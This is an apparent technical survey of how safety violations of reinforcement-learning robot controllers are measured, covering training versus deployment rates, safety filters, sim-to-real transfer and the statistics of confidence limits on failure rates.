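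Time to recover is therefore useful for judging how stable training is, but not for measuring total harm. An average over completed recoveries also leaves out the worst case, a violation that lasts until the end of training, because it has no recovery time. Time to recover uses averages over whole epochs, while the consecutive-cost metric measures runs of unsafe steps within an episode.

The unsafe fraction is also hard to interpret near the limit. Lagrangian methods usually end up close to the limit because a higher cost often allows a higher return. If the limit is 25 and a policy's true average cost is exactly 25, chance puts the measured average above the limit in about half of the epochs. That policy would have an unsafe fraction near 50% but a very small excess. A more cautious policy with a true average of 15 might have an unsafe fraction of zero. A high fraction can therefore mean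 anything from serious violations to an average cost right at the limit, and readers need the excess to tell which.

Belouadah and colleagues count violations only after the first 30% of training. This is reasonable for studying whether a learner settles down, because nearly every learner is unsafe at the beginning. But it leaves out the period when most of the harm may occur. In the earlier example, with 20% unsafe steps in the first million and 1% afterwards, the first three million of the ten million steps contain 220,000 of the 290,000 unsafe steps. In the other seven million, episodes of 1,000 steps contain an average of 10 unsafe steps, so with a limit of 25 per episode, the violation frequency would be close to zero.

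### Counting failures

An average cost limit is of little use when a single violation can destroy the machine, so researchers often count failures instead. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports the total number of failures during training, where a failure means entering a forbidden state.

Their method, Dyna-SAuR, moves most of the failures that a learner needs for its training into a model:

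1. It fits a model of the machine to an initial set of recorded data. The model consists of several networks, and where their predictions disagree, the method treats the model as unreliable.
2. It trains a safety filter inside the model. The filter learns to avoid both failures and situations in which the model is unreliable.
3. It trains the control policy with this filter in place, partly in the model and partly in the environment.
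4. It adds the new data to the old and starts again. As the model becomes reliable in more situations, the filter can allow more actions.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR with ten seeds on two simulated machines: a cart that had to reach a goal near the edge of its permitted range while balancing a pole, and Walker, a two-legged robot. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian. On the cart task, it failed at most once per seed and had the highest return among the methods with a safety mechanism. On Walker, its return was about as high as PPO-Lagrangian's. A model-based learner without a safety mechanism had higher returns than all of these methods.

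In a further test on the cart, all of the filter's simulated practice runs started from the machine's usual starting states. Normally, many of them start from states in earlier simulated runs that had gone wrong. There were more failures in the environment after this change, so practising near simulated failures had apparently helped to prevent real ones.

The totals exclude the earliest steps. Dyna-SAuR receives its initial data ready-made, and PPO-Lagrangian and one other method had an equal number of uncounted warm-up steps. This makes the comparison fairer, but anyone who has to collect the initial data on a new machine would need to add the failures from that phase.

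For failures that end the episode, a count is a better measure than a rate, because each failure barely changes the cost rate. Reports should give the number of training steps alongside the count, since a method can keep its total low by hardly using the machine.

### When a violation in training does harm

All of these experiments took place in simulation, so none of the violations hurt anyone or broke anything. The counts are forecasts of what would happen if someone trained a controller on a real machine with the same method. Ray and colleagues expected training on real machines to become more common, because simulators are hard to build for very complex systems and for tasks that involve people. Zhang and colleagues still list tests on real robots as future work.

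If a controller learns only in a simulator, there is little reason to prefer a method with a low cost rate during training, unless it also produces a better final policy. The rate can still help diagnose unstable training.

On a real machine, unsafe steps in training and in use cause the same kind of damage and belong in the same sum. Suppose method A has 290,000 unsafe steps during training and produces a policy that is unsafe on 0.5% of steps. Method B has only 29,000 during training, but its final policy is unsafe on 1% of steps. If the finished controller then runs for ten million steps, the number of unsafe steps on the real machine is:

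| Where training takes place | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| simulator | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| real machine | 340,000 | 129,000 |

A is the better choice if the controllers train in a simulator, and B is better if they train on the real machine. The advantage of A's safer final policy grows with use, so after about 52 million steps A is better even if it trained on the real machine. This calculation assumes that all unsafe steps are equally harmful and that the machine survives them. If one bad collision would wreck the machine, A might never finish training.

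## The rate after training and why it differs

The comparison of methods A and B assumed that the finished policies had unsafe rates of 0.5% and 1%. In practice, someone has to run each policy and count its unsafe actions, and the measured rate depends on how they do this.

### How to measure a finished policy

A deployment measurement has six steps:

1. Freeze the policy, so that it stops learning.
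2. Choose the checkpoint, which is the saved version of the policy to test.
3. Turn exploration noise off or leave it on.
4. Draw new starting states.
5. Keep the safety filter or remove it.
6. Run the policy, and count the safe actions and all actions.

If a controller keeps learning while its safe actions are counted, the count combines actions from several policies. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) let a simulated rover keep learning while in use. A neural network drove the rover between obstacles, and a simple backup controller took over whenever the network proposed an action that might leave it too late to brake. This happened in 456 of 10,000 runs, or 4.6%. Phan and colleagues also froze the network before and after these runs and tested each version alone from the same 1,000 starting positions. The first version proposed an unrecoverable action in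 10% of runs and the last in 0.8%, so 4.6% is not the rate for either version.

The latest checkpoint from a training run isn't always the safest. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025), a general-purpose robot policy called Octo learned air hockey from demonstrations. When it ran without a safety layer, its constraint violations grew with further training, even though the demonstrations included safe play by an expert.

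Testing every checkpoint and reporting the best result makes a policy look safer than it is. Suppose a training run saves 20 checkpoints, all of which violate a constraint in 10% of episodes, and each is tested for ten episodes. Each checkpoint has a 35% chance of completing its test without a violation, so the chance that at least one of the 20 will show no violations is 99.98%. In use, that checkpoint will still violate the constraint in 10% of episodes. To avoid this bias, one can choose the checkpoint on one set of test episodes and measure its violation rate on another.

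Exploration noise can raise or lower the share of safe actions. Suppose a motor command is safe up to 1, the policy's mean command is 0.9, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then 16% of commands exceed the limit with the noise on, and none do with it off. But if the mean command is 1.05, turning the noise off raises the unsafe share from 69% to 100%. The test should use the same noise setting the machine will run with.

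The rate applies only to the starting states and surroundings used in the test. The rover's starting positions were random, but its 12 obstacles stood in the same places as in training, so the 0.8% holds only for that course. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes tests of a legged robot on simple terrain, chosen because the tests were meant to check constraints, not how well the robot handles rough ground.

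That robot also shows why it helps to count each constraint separately. Over 5,000 test episodes, it never violated a hard constraint, one that guards against outright failure. Among the soft constraints, it exceeded the limit on knee torque 0.006% of the time and the limit on how far its leg joints may deviate 6.45% of the time. A version trained without soft constraints exceeded these limits 13.92% and 38.60% of the time. A single combined share would mostly reflect the joint limit and give little information about knee torque.

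Keeping or removing the filter can change the rate more than all the other choices, because when the filter is on, the count of safe actions reflects the filter as well as the policy.

### Why the rate usually improves after training

The deployment share leaves out two kinds of unsafe action that lower the training-time share, namely early mistakes and actions due to exploration. Let u(k) be the unsafe rate that the policy at stage k of training would have without exploration noise, and let x(k) be the extra unsafe rate that the noise causes. With K stages of equal length,

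training-time unsafe rate = average over k of [u(k) + x(k)]

deployment unsafe rate = u(K)

if the noise is off in deployment and nothing else changes. Take again the controller that acts unsafely on 20% of its first million steps and on 1% of the next nine million. Its training-time unsafe rate is 2.9%. If exploration noise causes 0.4 points of the later 1%, the deployment rate is 0.6%. Of the difference of 2.3 points, 1.9 come from dropping the first million steps and 0.4 from turning off the noise.

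*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) provides an example of early mistakes dropping out. SAC, when it learned without a filter, violated constraints throughout the early part of training, but the running total of violations flattened as the policy converged. (With a strict filter, there were no violations in either of the two tasks over five seeds.)

The total number of violations doesn't always level off. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner without a filter had to cross a slippery grid with lava. It reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that SAC's final policy was safe on some tasks, but on a quadrotor task and a version of air hockey it still broke the constraints and performed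 better because of it. More training will probably not remove violations that increase reward.

A plot of violations over the course of training may consist of deployment measurements. In *CAPSULE*, the results come from ten evaluation episodes after each policy update. Such a curve shows how the policy improves, but the sum of its points isn't the number of violations that occurred in training.

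*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* has figures from both training and testing for seven simulated tasks. The shield is a filter that builds its own model of the environment from the learner's experience. It blocks actions that led to undesired behaviour before, along with actions that the model treats as equivalent, and it allows actions for which there is no data yet. Every 10,000 training steps, the authors tested the current controller. At the end they took the controller with the highest mean reward in those tests, ran it for 30 episodes, and calculated the fraction of episodes without undesired behaviour. They repeated all of this 30 times for each task and method. The learning algorithms were PPO and an early version of DQN, so the numbers are now history:

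| Task | Unsafe training episodes, without → with shield | Safe test episodes, without → with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1,884 → 177 | 100% → 100% |
| Grid with a second robot | 6,996 → 5,623 | 80% → 73% |
| Cliff walk | 1,493 → 478 | 100% → 100% |
| Taxi | 8,723 → 38 | 57% → 100% |
| Self-driving car | 6,403 → 5,662 | 100% → 100% |
| Sidewalk | 374 → 273 | 93% → 89% |
| Car racing | 180 → 42 | 100% → 100% |

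The self-driving car has a particularly large gap between training and testing. Its episodes end when the car hits a wall or after 45 steps. In 200,000 training steps, the ordinary learner had 6,403 episodes that ended in a crash, which left room for at most about 4,300 without one. At least about 60% of its training episodes therefore ended in a crash, yet the resulting controllers were safe in all or nearly all of their test episodes.

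Fewer unsafe episodes in training did not reliably lead to a safer controller. The shield reduced them on all seven tasks, but the safe rate rose only for the taxi. It fell on two tasks, where the authors suspect that the shield also blocked useful exploration. The shield also tended to lengthen episodes, so the same number of training steps contained fewer of them, which may explain some of the reduction. The authors don't specify whether the shield stayed on during the tests. If it did, the safe rates with the shield describe the controller and the shield together.

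### When the filter comes off

If a filter keeps every executed action safe during training, the share of safe actions can fall below 100% when the controller is deployed without the filter.

Phan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with a simulated pendulum that the controller had to balance. They called an action unrecoverable if, within one step, it would lead to a state from which the backup controller could no longer guarantee safety. They then compared two ways of handling such actions in training:

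- Replacement: the filter executes a recoverable action instead, the learner trains on that action, and the episode continues.
- Penalty: the learner trains on its own unrecoverable action with a large negative reward, and the backup controller brings the episode to a safe end.

The researchers tried two kinds of replacement action: the backup controller's action and a random recoverable one. They trained each policy for a million steps with either TRPO or DDPG, both algorithms from 2015. They then tested all the policies without a filter, starting from the same 1,000 states. Each test run ended at the first unrecoverable action or after 500 steps.

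| Training | Algorithm | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Average length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by the backup's action | TRPO | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.2 steps |
| | DDPG | 1,000 of 1,000 | 14.6 steps |
| Replacement by a random action | TRPO | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1.9 steps |
| | DDPG | 1,000 of 1,000 | 14 steps |
| Penalty | TRPO | 0 of 1,000 | 500 steps |
| | DDPG | 0 of 1,000 | 500 steps |

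No unrecoverable action reached the pendulum during training with either approach, so the executed share could not have predicted this result. The policies trained on replacements received only records of recoverable actions, and nothing in those records indicated that the learner's own proposals were bad.

The share of safe actions understates the failure. Most of these tests had one unrecoverable action in about 15 steps, so around 93% of their actions were recoverable, but every run had at least one violation.

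Phan and colleagues seem to have trained each combination only once, and a pendulum is a very simple system, so the split between 1,000 and 0 may not occur in other tasks. Later results are more mixed. A penalty eliminated interventions in one of the pendulum tests by Krasowski and colleagues but made them more frequent on the navigation task of Markgraf and colleagues.

The problem persists with newer methods. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) studies robots that must reach their goals without hitting each other or obstacles. Policies trained with SAC behind a filter collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. With IQL, an algorithm that learns from recorded data and stays close to the actions in it, the figure was 8.0%. The paper then adds a second training objective that makes the policy imitate the filtered actions. With both objectives,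 no policy collided in the training setting of three robots and four obstacles.

In a test with 16 robots, however, these policies collided in 2% to 13% of episodes. Giving the reward more weight relative to the other objective increased the share of robots that reached their goals from 93.2% to as much as 97.9% and caused no collisions in the training setting, but it led to more collisions with 16 robots. Testing only in the training setting would therefore have favoured the policies that collided most with 16 robots.

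One can also keep the filter on after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy may come to depend on its filter but notes that this does no harm if the filter stays on. According to *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), a policy trained behind a filter has to keep it in deployment, because the safety guarantee covers only the filtered actions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy can learn strategies that don't trigger unnecessary interventions.

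Adding a filter only after training creates the opposite mismatch, which Walter and colleagues described for policies that have come to rely on unsafe actions. *FAITH* (2026) tests a similar case, in which a policy trained without the filter affecting the robot's motion had a lower return and was slightly less safe.

### Training flights with a real drone

Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, trained a controller on a small, real quadrotor that flew through an artificial canyon in their laboratory. The canyon narrows towards the end, where air reflected off the walls pushes the drone around more.

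For each action that the network proposed, a program computed all the states the drone could reach over the next few steps under any disturbance within certain bounds. The action counted as safe if

- none of those states touched an obstacle, and
- the drone could get back to its current state from all of them.

If the action failed either test, a standard feedback controller called a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) set the command for that step, and the network skipped its training update.

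The bounds on the disturbance strongly affect which actions are labelled safe, because a larger assumed disturbance means more reachable states and therefore more actions that might end at a wall. Hadjiloizou and colleagues compared fixed worst-case bounds with learned bounds, which predicted the coming disturbance from recent states, commands and disturbances and extended three standard deviations either side of the predicted mean. Over five flights with each, an average of 24.99% of the network's actions in the canyon were labelled safe with the worst-case bounds and 63.1% with the learned bounds.

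These are shares of proposed actions during training, and comparing them measures how much freedom the filter gave the learner. With the worst-case bounds, the LQR took over for long stretches in the narrow part of the canyon, so the network got few training updates where flying was hardest. The higher share doesn't mean that the second network flew better, because the same command in the same place can be labelled unsafe under wide bounds and safe under narrow ones.

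The averages also give each place equal weight, regardless of how many steps the drone spent there. Hadjiloizou and colleagues divided the canyon into a grid of 2 cm cells, calculated the share of safe actions in each visited cell, and averaged over the cells. If the drone spends 100 steps in one cell, 10 of them safe, and a single safe step in another, the average over cells is 55%, but only 11 of the 101 actions (11%) are safe. The two figures can easily differ near a wall, where a drone may hover for a long time before it is stable enough to move on.

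The study gives no safe-action share for the finished controller, and neither percentage can substitute for it. Measuring it would require freezing the network, flying it through the canyon again, and labeling all its actions with a single set of bounds. The share would probably be close to the LQR's, because the network was trained to reduce the difference between its commands and the LQR's. The learned bounds suit gusts of wind, which follow patterns, but according to the study they don't cover a person suddenly pushing the drone.

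### From a model to the machine

Most controllers learn in a simulator or a simplified model. When they move to the real machine, the rate can change even if the policy, the starting states and the filter stay the same, because the machine responds differently. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, fast motion may cause slight violations because the model leaves out the motors' torque and the low-level controller.

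Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, derive a limit on how much such a simplification can reduce safety. Their example is a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. It has to tilt to fly sideways, and tilting takes time. The simple model used in training ignores this delay and treats the tilt angle as a command that takes effect at once. After training, the policy runs on the full model without further learning, and a low-level controller steers the actual tilt toward the commanded angle.

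If the policy stays safe in the simple model with a probability of at least 1 − δ over a run of T steps, then in the full model

probability of a safe run ≥ 1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD) / (1 − α)

where

- e₀ is the expected difference between the actual and commanded tilt at the start,
- α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference that remains after each step,
- β is how much a change in the command adds to the difference,
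- D is an upper limit on the total expected change in commands over the run, and
- L is how strongly a given difference in tilt can change the probabilities of the next position and speed.

In the proof, the tracking error at each step makes the full model's probabilities differ from the simple model's by at most L times that error. Over a whole run, the probability of any outcome, including a run without violations, can differ by at most the sum of these amounts. Because the error shrinks by the factor α at each step, the sum can't exceed L(e₀ + βD) / (1 − α).

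For example, let δ = 0.025, L = 0.2, α = 0.5, e₀ = 0.05 and β = 0.1. With D = 1, at least 91.5% of runs are safe on the full model, and at least 97.5% on the simple one. With D = 10, the guarantee for the full model falls to 55.5%, and from about D = 24 it is below zero, which makes it useless. D is the sum of all the changes in the command, so the guarantee tends to weaken as runs get longer. A designer can compensate by requiring a smaller δ in training or by using a low-level controller that tracks better.

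In simulation, Rabiei and colleagues trained a policy to fly to a point on the edge of the safe region, so any overshoot was a violation. They then tested it on the full model with low-level controllers of different speed and damping, using 100 starting states for each setting. Violations occurred only with controllers that were both slow and poorly damped, which also had the largest tracking errors.

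This supports the general idea that better tracking preserves safety, but it is a weak test of the formula. The formula assumes that the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most δ, which they set to 0.025. But in training they compared 0.025 with the average cost per step, which would allow five unsafe steps in a run of 200, ignoring discounting. The formula also needs some randomness in the motion, and their equations for the quadrotor contain no random term. Without randomness, even a tiny difference in tilt leads to a different next state with certainty, so no finite L exists.

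In *SPiDR* (2025), policies trained only in simulation met their safety constraints on two real robotic platforms. But hardware experiments that report the share of safe actions for the same controller both during training and in deployment seem to be rare. The drone study covers training, and the robot tests in *SPiDR* cover deployment.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) compares several methods on three tasks, with 20 training runs each. A second simulation stands in for the real machine, and the training simulation is deliberately too optimistic. SPiDR stayed safe in all three tasks, but its degree of caution had to be tuned for each "real" environment. On an actual machine, that tuning could require test runs, and any violations during them should also be counted. The paper's own method, Dejavu, needed no such tuning and earned more reward than the other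 safe methods. It tests candidate policies before adopting them, and a test may need more data when the gap between simulation and reality is larger.

Another approach is to let the policy adapt after the move, with a backup controller to catch its mistakes. Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. They deliberately undertrained its network to mimic a controller whose training model doesn't match the patient. An action counted as unrecoverable if the patient's blood sugar could fall too low even with the pump switched off from then on. On its own, the network proposed such a dose in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 more updates, made while the backup controller was in charge, it did so in none. Because the retrained network is a new policy, they had to measure its rate in a new set of test runs.

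## How much data a safety rate needs

A controller that completes 40 test episodes without a violation has a measured violation rate of zero, but its true rate could still be several per cent. The possible gap between the two rates depends mainly on the number of independent trials, and a log of a million steps may contain only a few dozen of them.

### No violations in n trials

Suppose that each trial violates the constraint with probability p, independently of the others. Then n trials in a row are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have a chance of just 5%:

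(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so the limit is about 3/n.

In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated drone that flies to a point and hovers there. Its policy picks from a fixed table of feedback controllers, each of which stabilises the drone, rather than commanding the rotors directly. They ran four versions of the policy: the learned one, two that chose at random 10% or 30% of the time, and one that always chose at random. Each version flew 40 ten-second rollouts (test episodes), and no rollout ended unsafely.

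With n = 40, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%. So if the rollouts are independent, each version could still fail in about one flight in 14. Pooling all 160 rollouts would lower the limit to 1.9%, but pooling is valid only if the four versions are equally likely to fail. Tsai and colleagues argue that safety comes from the table of controllers and not from the policy that picks among them. That would justify pooling, but it is the claim the test is supposed to check.

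A proof also supports the claim, but it constructs a separate safe set for each controller, so it doesn't by itself show that switching between controllers is safe. The random version switched 987 times per rollout on average, so the test results matter more than they would if the proof covered switching.

A limit of this kind contains two probabilities. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the violation level, which limits how often new runs fail, from the confidence level, which allows for the chance that the sample was misleading. The two have very different effects on the amount of data:

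| Upper limit on the violation rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99.99999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,604 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 16,111 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 161,173 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to near-certainty takes only about five times as much data, but each tenfold reduction in the violation rate takes ten times as much. A real drone making ten-second flights would have to fly for 83 hours without a violation to establish the rate in the last row at 95% confidence.

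### Some violations

If k of the n trials have a violation, the same reasoning applies to the chance of seeing k or fewer. The upper limit is the p that solves

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. This is the exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit. For an interval with two ends, one puts 2.5% on each side. The lower end is the p at which k or more violations would have a chance of 2.5%. For 40 episodes:

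| Episodes with a violation | Measured rate | 95% upper limit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.2% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 11.3% | 0.06% to 13.2% |
| 2 | 5% | 14.9% | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| 4 | 10% | 21.4% | 2.8% to 23.7% |

With 40 episodes, then, a controller with one violation and a controller with four are hard to tell apart.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the upper limit on the failure rate as an acceptance test for controllers whose inner workings the buyer cannot see. The buyer accepts a controller only if this limit is at most 5%. An episode fails if the robot doesn't complete its task or if the episode's cost exceeds 100. They tried the test on 12 controllers in simulation, with 10,000 episodes for each controller at each level of sensor and motor noise.

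One controller for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of the episodes without noise, which is below the threshold, but the test rejected it because a correction for multiple tests raised its upper limit to 5.10%. GS and colleagues tested each controller at nine noise levels and wanted 90% confidence that all nine limits were correct. If each limit had a 10% chance of being wrong, and these errors were independent, at least one of the nine would be wrong 61% of the time, so they allowed each limit only a 10%/9 = 1.1% chance of being wrong. Without this correction, the limit would have been about 4.9%, and the controller would have passed.

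Choosing the best of several candidates, like choosing the best checkpoint, requires a similar correction unless the chosen one is tested again. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) estimates the risk of candidate plans from simulated rollouts and proves an upper limit on that risk for one fixed plan. If someone instead tests 20 plans with 40 rollouts each and picks one with no failures, dividing the 5% error probability among the 20 plans raises the upper limit on its risk from 7.2% to 13.9%.

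A controller can also have a low upper limit on its failure rate and still behave unsafely a lot, if the definition of failure is lenient. One controller from GS and colleagues, for a four-legged robot, never exceeded the cost budget in 10,000 episodes without noise, so the upper limit on its rate of exceeding the budget was 0.04%. Its average cost was still 29.67 per episode.

Test conditions can affect a safety rate much more than sampling error does. On a navigation task, a controller exceeded its cost budget in 2.1% of episodes without noise and in 15.2% with strong sensor noise. With 10,000 episodes per condition, chance accounts for well under a percentage point of that difference. Running more episodes without noise would have made the 2.1% figure more precise but would not have revealed the higher rate under noise.

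### Steps are not independent trials

Counting steps instead of episodes as trials can make the upper limit on the violation rate misleadingly small. Suppose a controller completes 128 episodes of 1,000 steps each without a violation. The upper limit is 2.3% if the trials are episodes (n = 128), but 0.0023% if they are steps (n = 128,000).

The 128 clean episodes give an upper limit of 2.3% on the fraction of episodes with a violation. Treating steps as independent gives a limit on the fraction of unsafe steps that is a thousand times lower. But unsafe steps cluster, so the fraction of unsafe steps can be as high as the fraction of episodes with a violation. Without other evidence about how long violations last, the upper limit for steps is therefore also 2.3%.

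The design effect expresses how much information correlated steps lose. With 0/1 costs, let σ² be the variance of a step's cost, and let r be the correlation between the costs of two steps in the same episode. The number of unsafe steps in an episode of T steps then has the variance

Tσ² + T(T − 1)rσ²

The first term is the variance that independent steps would have. The second comes from the T(T − 1) ordered pairs of different steps. Dividing the whole by Tσ² gives

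design effect = 1 + (T − 1)r

and the effective sample size is the number of steps divided by the design effect. With T = 1,000 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 100.9, so 128,000 steps carry about as much information as 1,270 independent ones. Other correlations give:

| r | Effective number of steps | Approximate upper limit with no unsafe step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128,000 | 0.0023% |
| 0.001 | 64,000 | 0.0047% |
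| 0.01 | 11,600 | 0.026% |
| 0.1 | 1,270 | 0.24% |
| 1 | 128 | 2.3% |

Even a correlation of 0.001, which would be hard to notice in a log, halves the effective sample. With r = 0.1, an episode is never worth more than ten independent steps, however long it is. Running more episodes is then much more useful than running longer ones. (In practice the correlation usually fades as steps get further apart, so r is an average over all pairs, and longer episodes help somewhat.)

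If a log contains violations, one can estimate the design effect by dividing the variance of the episodes' unsafe shares by p(1 − p)/T, where p is the overall unsafe share. For example, if one episode in four has 100 unsafe steps out of 1,000 and the others have none, the design effect is 77 and r is about 0.08. A log without violations gives no information about r, so r has to be assumed.

Resampling by episode avoids the need for r:

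1. Record the number of unsafe steps and the total number of steps in each of the n episodes.
2. Draw n episodes at random from this list, allowing repeats.
3. Calculate the unsafe share over all steps of the drawn episodes.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose 4 of 40 episodes have 250 unsafe steps each and the others have none. The unsafe share is 1,000 of 40,000 steps, or 2.5%. Treating the steps as independent gives an interval of about 2.3% to 2.7%. Resampling by episode gives 0.6% to 5.0%, because a redrawn set may contain only one bad episode or, counting repeats, as many as eight. Resampling fails if there are no violations, because every redrawn set also has none and the interval shrinks to zero, so one needs the exact limit instead.

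A more cautious option is Hoeffding's inequality, which GS and colleagues use for average rewards and costs. It requires only independent episodes and a known range of possible values. If the unsafe share of an episode can be anything from 0 to 1, then with confidence 1 − δ

true average share ≤ measured average share + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The four-legged robot had an average cost of 29.67, and 10,000 episodes gave an upper limit of 44.67 on the true average. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step's cost is 0 or 1, the measured safe-action share is 97.0%, and the true share is at least 95.5%. With only 40 episodes and 95% confidence, the inequality adds 19 percentage points to the measured unsafe share, which is too much for most purposes.

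### One controller or a training method

All of these limits apply to one fixed controller. A claim about a training method is about the controllers it would produce if run again, so each independent trial is a whole training run with its own seed. GS and colleagues trained one controller per algorithm and robot, always with seed 0. Their 10,000 episodes can justify accepting or rejecting that controller, but they provide very little evidence about the algorithm.

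Suppose a method produces five controllers from five seeds and all five are safe. The upper limit on the fraction of training runs that produce an unsafe controller is 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%, no matter how many episodes each controller completed. Getting this limit down to 5% would take 59 training runs, all with safe results. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), in which language models help to set up the training of robot policies, gives intervals at this level. Each of its trials is a complete generation and training run, and ten successes out of ten lead to a 95% interval of 72% to 100%. (This is a Wilson interval, an approximation that is slightly narrower here than the exact one.)

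Differences between runs can be far larger than a count of steps would suggest. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, trained a simulated robot arm to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides. Their method first learned skills from recorded safe and unsafe attempts. They counted unsafe steps over 50,000 steps of training and compared the result with PARROT, an earlier method that learned only from good attempts. Both methods are history now, but the spread between runs is instructive:

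| Task | Unsafe steps, SAFER | Unsafe steps, PARROT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 610 ± 184 | 6,332 ± 3,026 |
| 2 | 51 ± 61 | 307 ± 291 |
| 4 | 455 ± 470 | 541 ± 461 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations. If all steps were independent and had the same unsafe rate, a count of 455 would have a standard deviation of about 21. The actual standard deviation was 470, about 22 times as large. Treating steps as independent trials would make the difference of 86 between the methods on task 4 look significant, although it is small compared with the spread between runs. The difference on task 1 is large enough to be convincing.

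Running many episodes per seed is still worthwhile, because each controller's own rate is also uncertain. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which one policy faces many tasks. It uses rollouts on each sampled task to calculate a lower confidence limit on performance there, then uses these limits to bound the chance that the policy does worse than a given level on a new task. The same method would suit safety rates, with seeds in place of tasks and episodes in place of rollouts. More episodes would tighten the limit for each seed, but the bound for a new seed would not improve much without more seeds.

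### Searching for rare failures

If a controller fails once in 100,000 episodes, engineers will probably never see how it fails in ordinary testing. They therefore make failures more likely in the test, either by choosing difficult conditions more often or by searching for conditions in which the controller fails.

Importance sampling does the first and then corrects for it. Suppose a car meets ice in one episode out of 1,000, crashes in 20% of the icy episodes, and never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is 0.02%, so 1,000 ordinary test episodes would most likely contain no crash at all. If half of the test episodes are icy instead, about 100 out of 1,000 will end in a crash. The raw rate of 10% is clearly not the rate in use. To correct it, each episode gets the weight

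w = probability of its conditions in use / probability of its conditions in the test

which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for an icy episode. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed episodes divided by the number of test episodes:

100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.02%

This estimate has a random error of roughly a tenth of its value. Ordinary testing would take more than half a million episodes to reach the same precision.

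The result depends on knowing how common ice is. If ice is actually present in one episode out of 100, the crash rate is 0.2%, and the test data won't show that the assumed frequency was wrong. The test must also include every kind of condition in which the controller can fail, since weighting can't recover failures that had no chance of occurring in the test.

An adversarial search instead uses the results of earlier tests to pick the next one. It might move an obstacle a little, keep the change if the car came closer to it, and continue until there is a collision. This is an efficient way to find out how a controller fails. But if 50 out of 200 attempts end in a collision, the crash rate is not 25%, because the search moved towards collisions. There is usually no simple weight that corrects for this, since each attempt depends on the ones before it and nobody knows how often such an arrangement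 would occur in use. To get a rate, one can describe the dangerous conditions that the search found, estimate how common they are, and sample from them at random.

A search may find few failures only because it is weak. GS and colleagues also tested their four-legged robot with what they call bounded adversarial noise. The controller failed in 3.1% of episodes with this sensor noise set to 0.06, but in 91.2% with ordinary random noise set to 0.05. The two settings may use different scales, but the adversarial test did not find the worst disturbance the robot might meet.

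Failures found this way can also improve the controller. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on a policy's violation probability, each with its own region of states, and generates risky training scenarios from the difference between the regions.

### Certificates from a limited number of runs

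Several methods build these limits into the training process. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022) start with an existing controller for a small wheeled robot, which has to evade a moving obstacle in a prescribed way. They add random disturbances to its commands and simulate 50 runs. All 50 obeyed the rule. If more than 5% of runs broke it, the chance of this result would be less than 0.95^50 = 7.7%, so they state with 92.3% confidence that the disturbed controller is safe in at least 95% of runs. (For 95% confidence they would have needed 59 runs.)

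The learner may then change the controller's commands, but only within the range of those disturbances. Another 50 simulated runs test the learned policy, because learned changes can affect the robot differently from random noise. These runs had no safety violations either. The method, which is no longer used, allowed changes of at most 0.002 m/s in speed and 0.01 rad/s in turning, so the learner had little opportunity to make the robot less safe or much better.

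Their calculation also works for graded measurements. Each run gets a score, and the worst score among n runs serves as the limit. For example, a drone flown by the learned policy of Tsai and colleagues never pitched by more than 0.314 radians (18 degrees) in 40 rollouts. If the rollouts were independent, we can be 95% confident that at least 92.8% of such flights stay within that angle. This is more informative than a count of zero failures, because an engineer can compare 18 degrees with the angle at which the drone would lose control.

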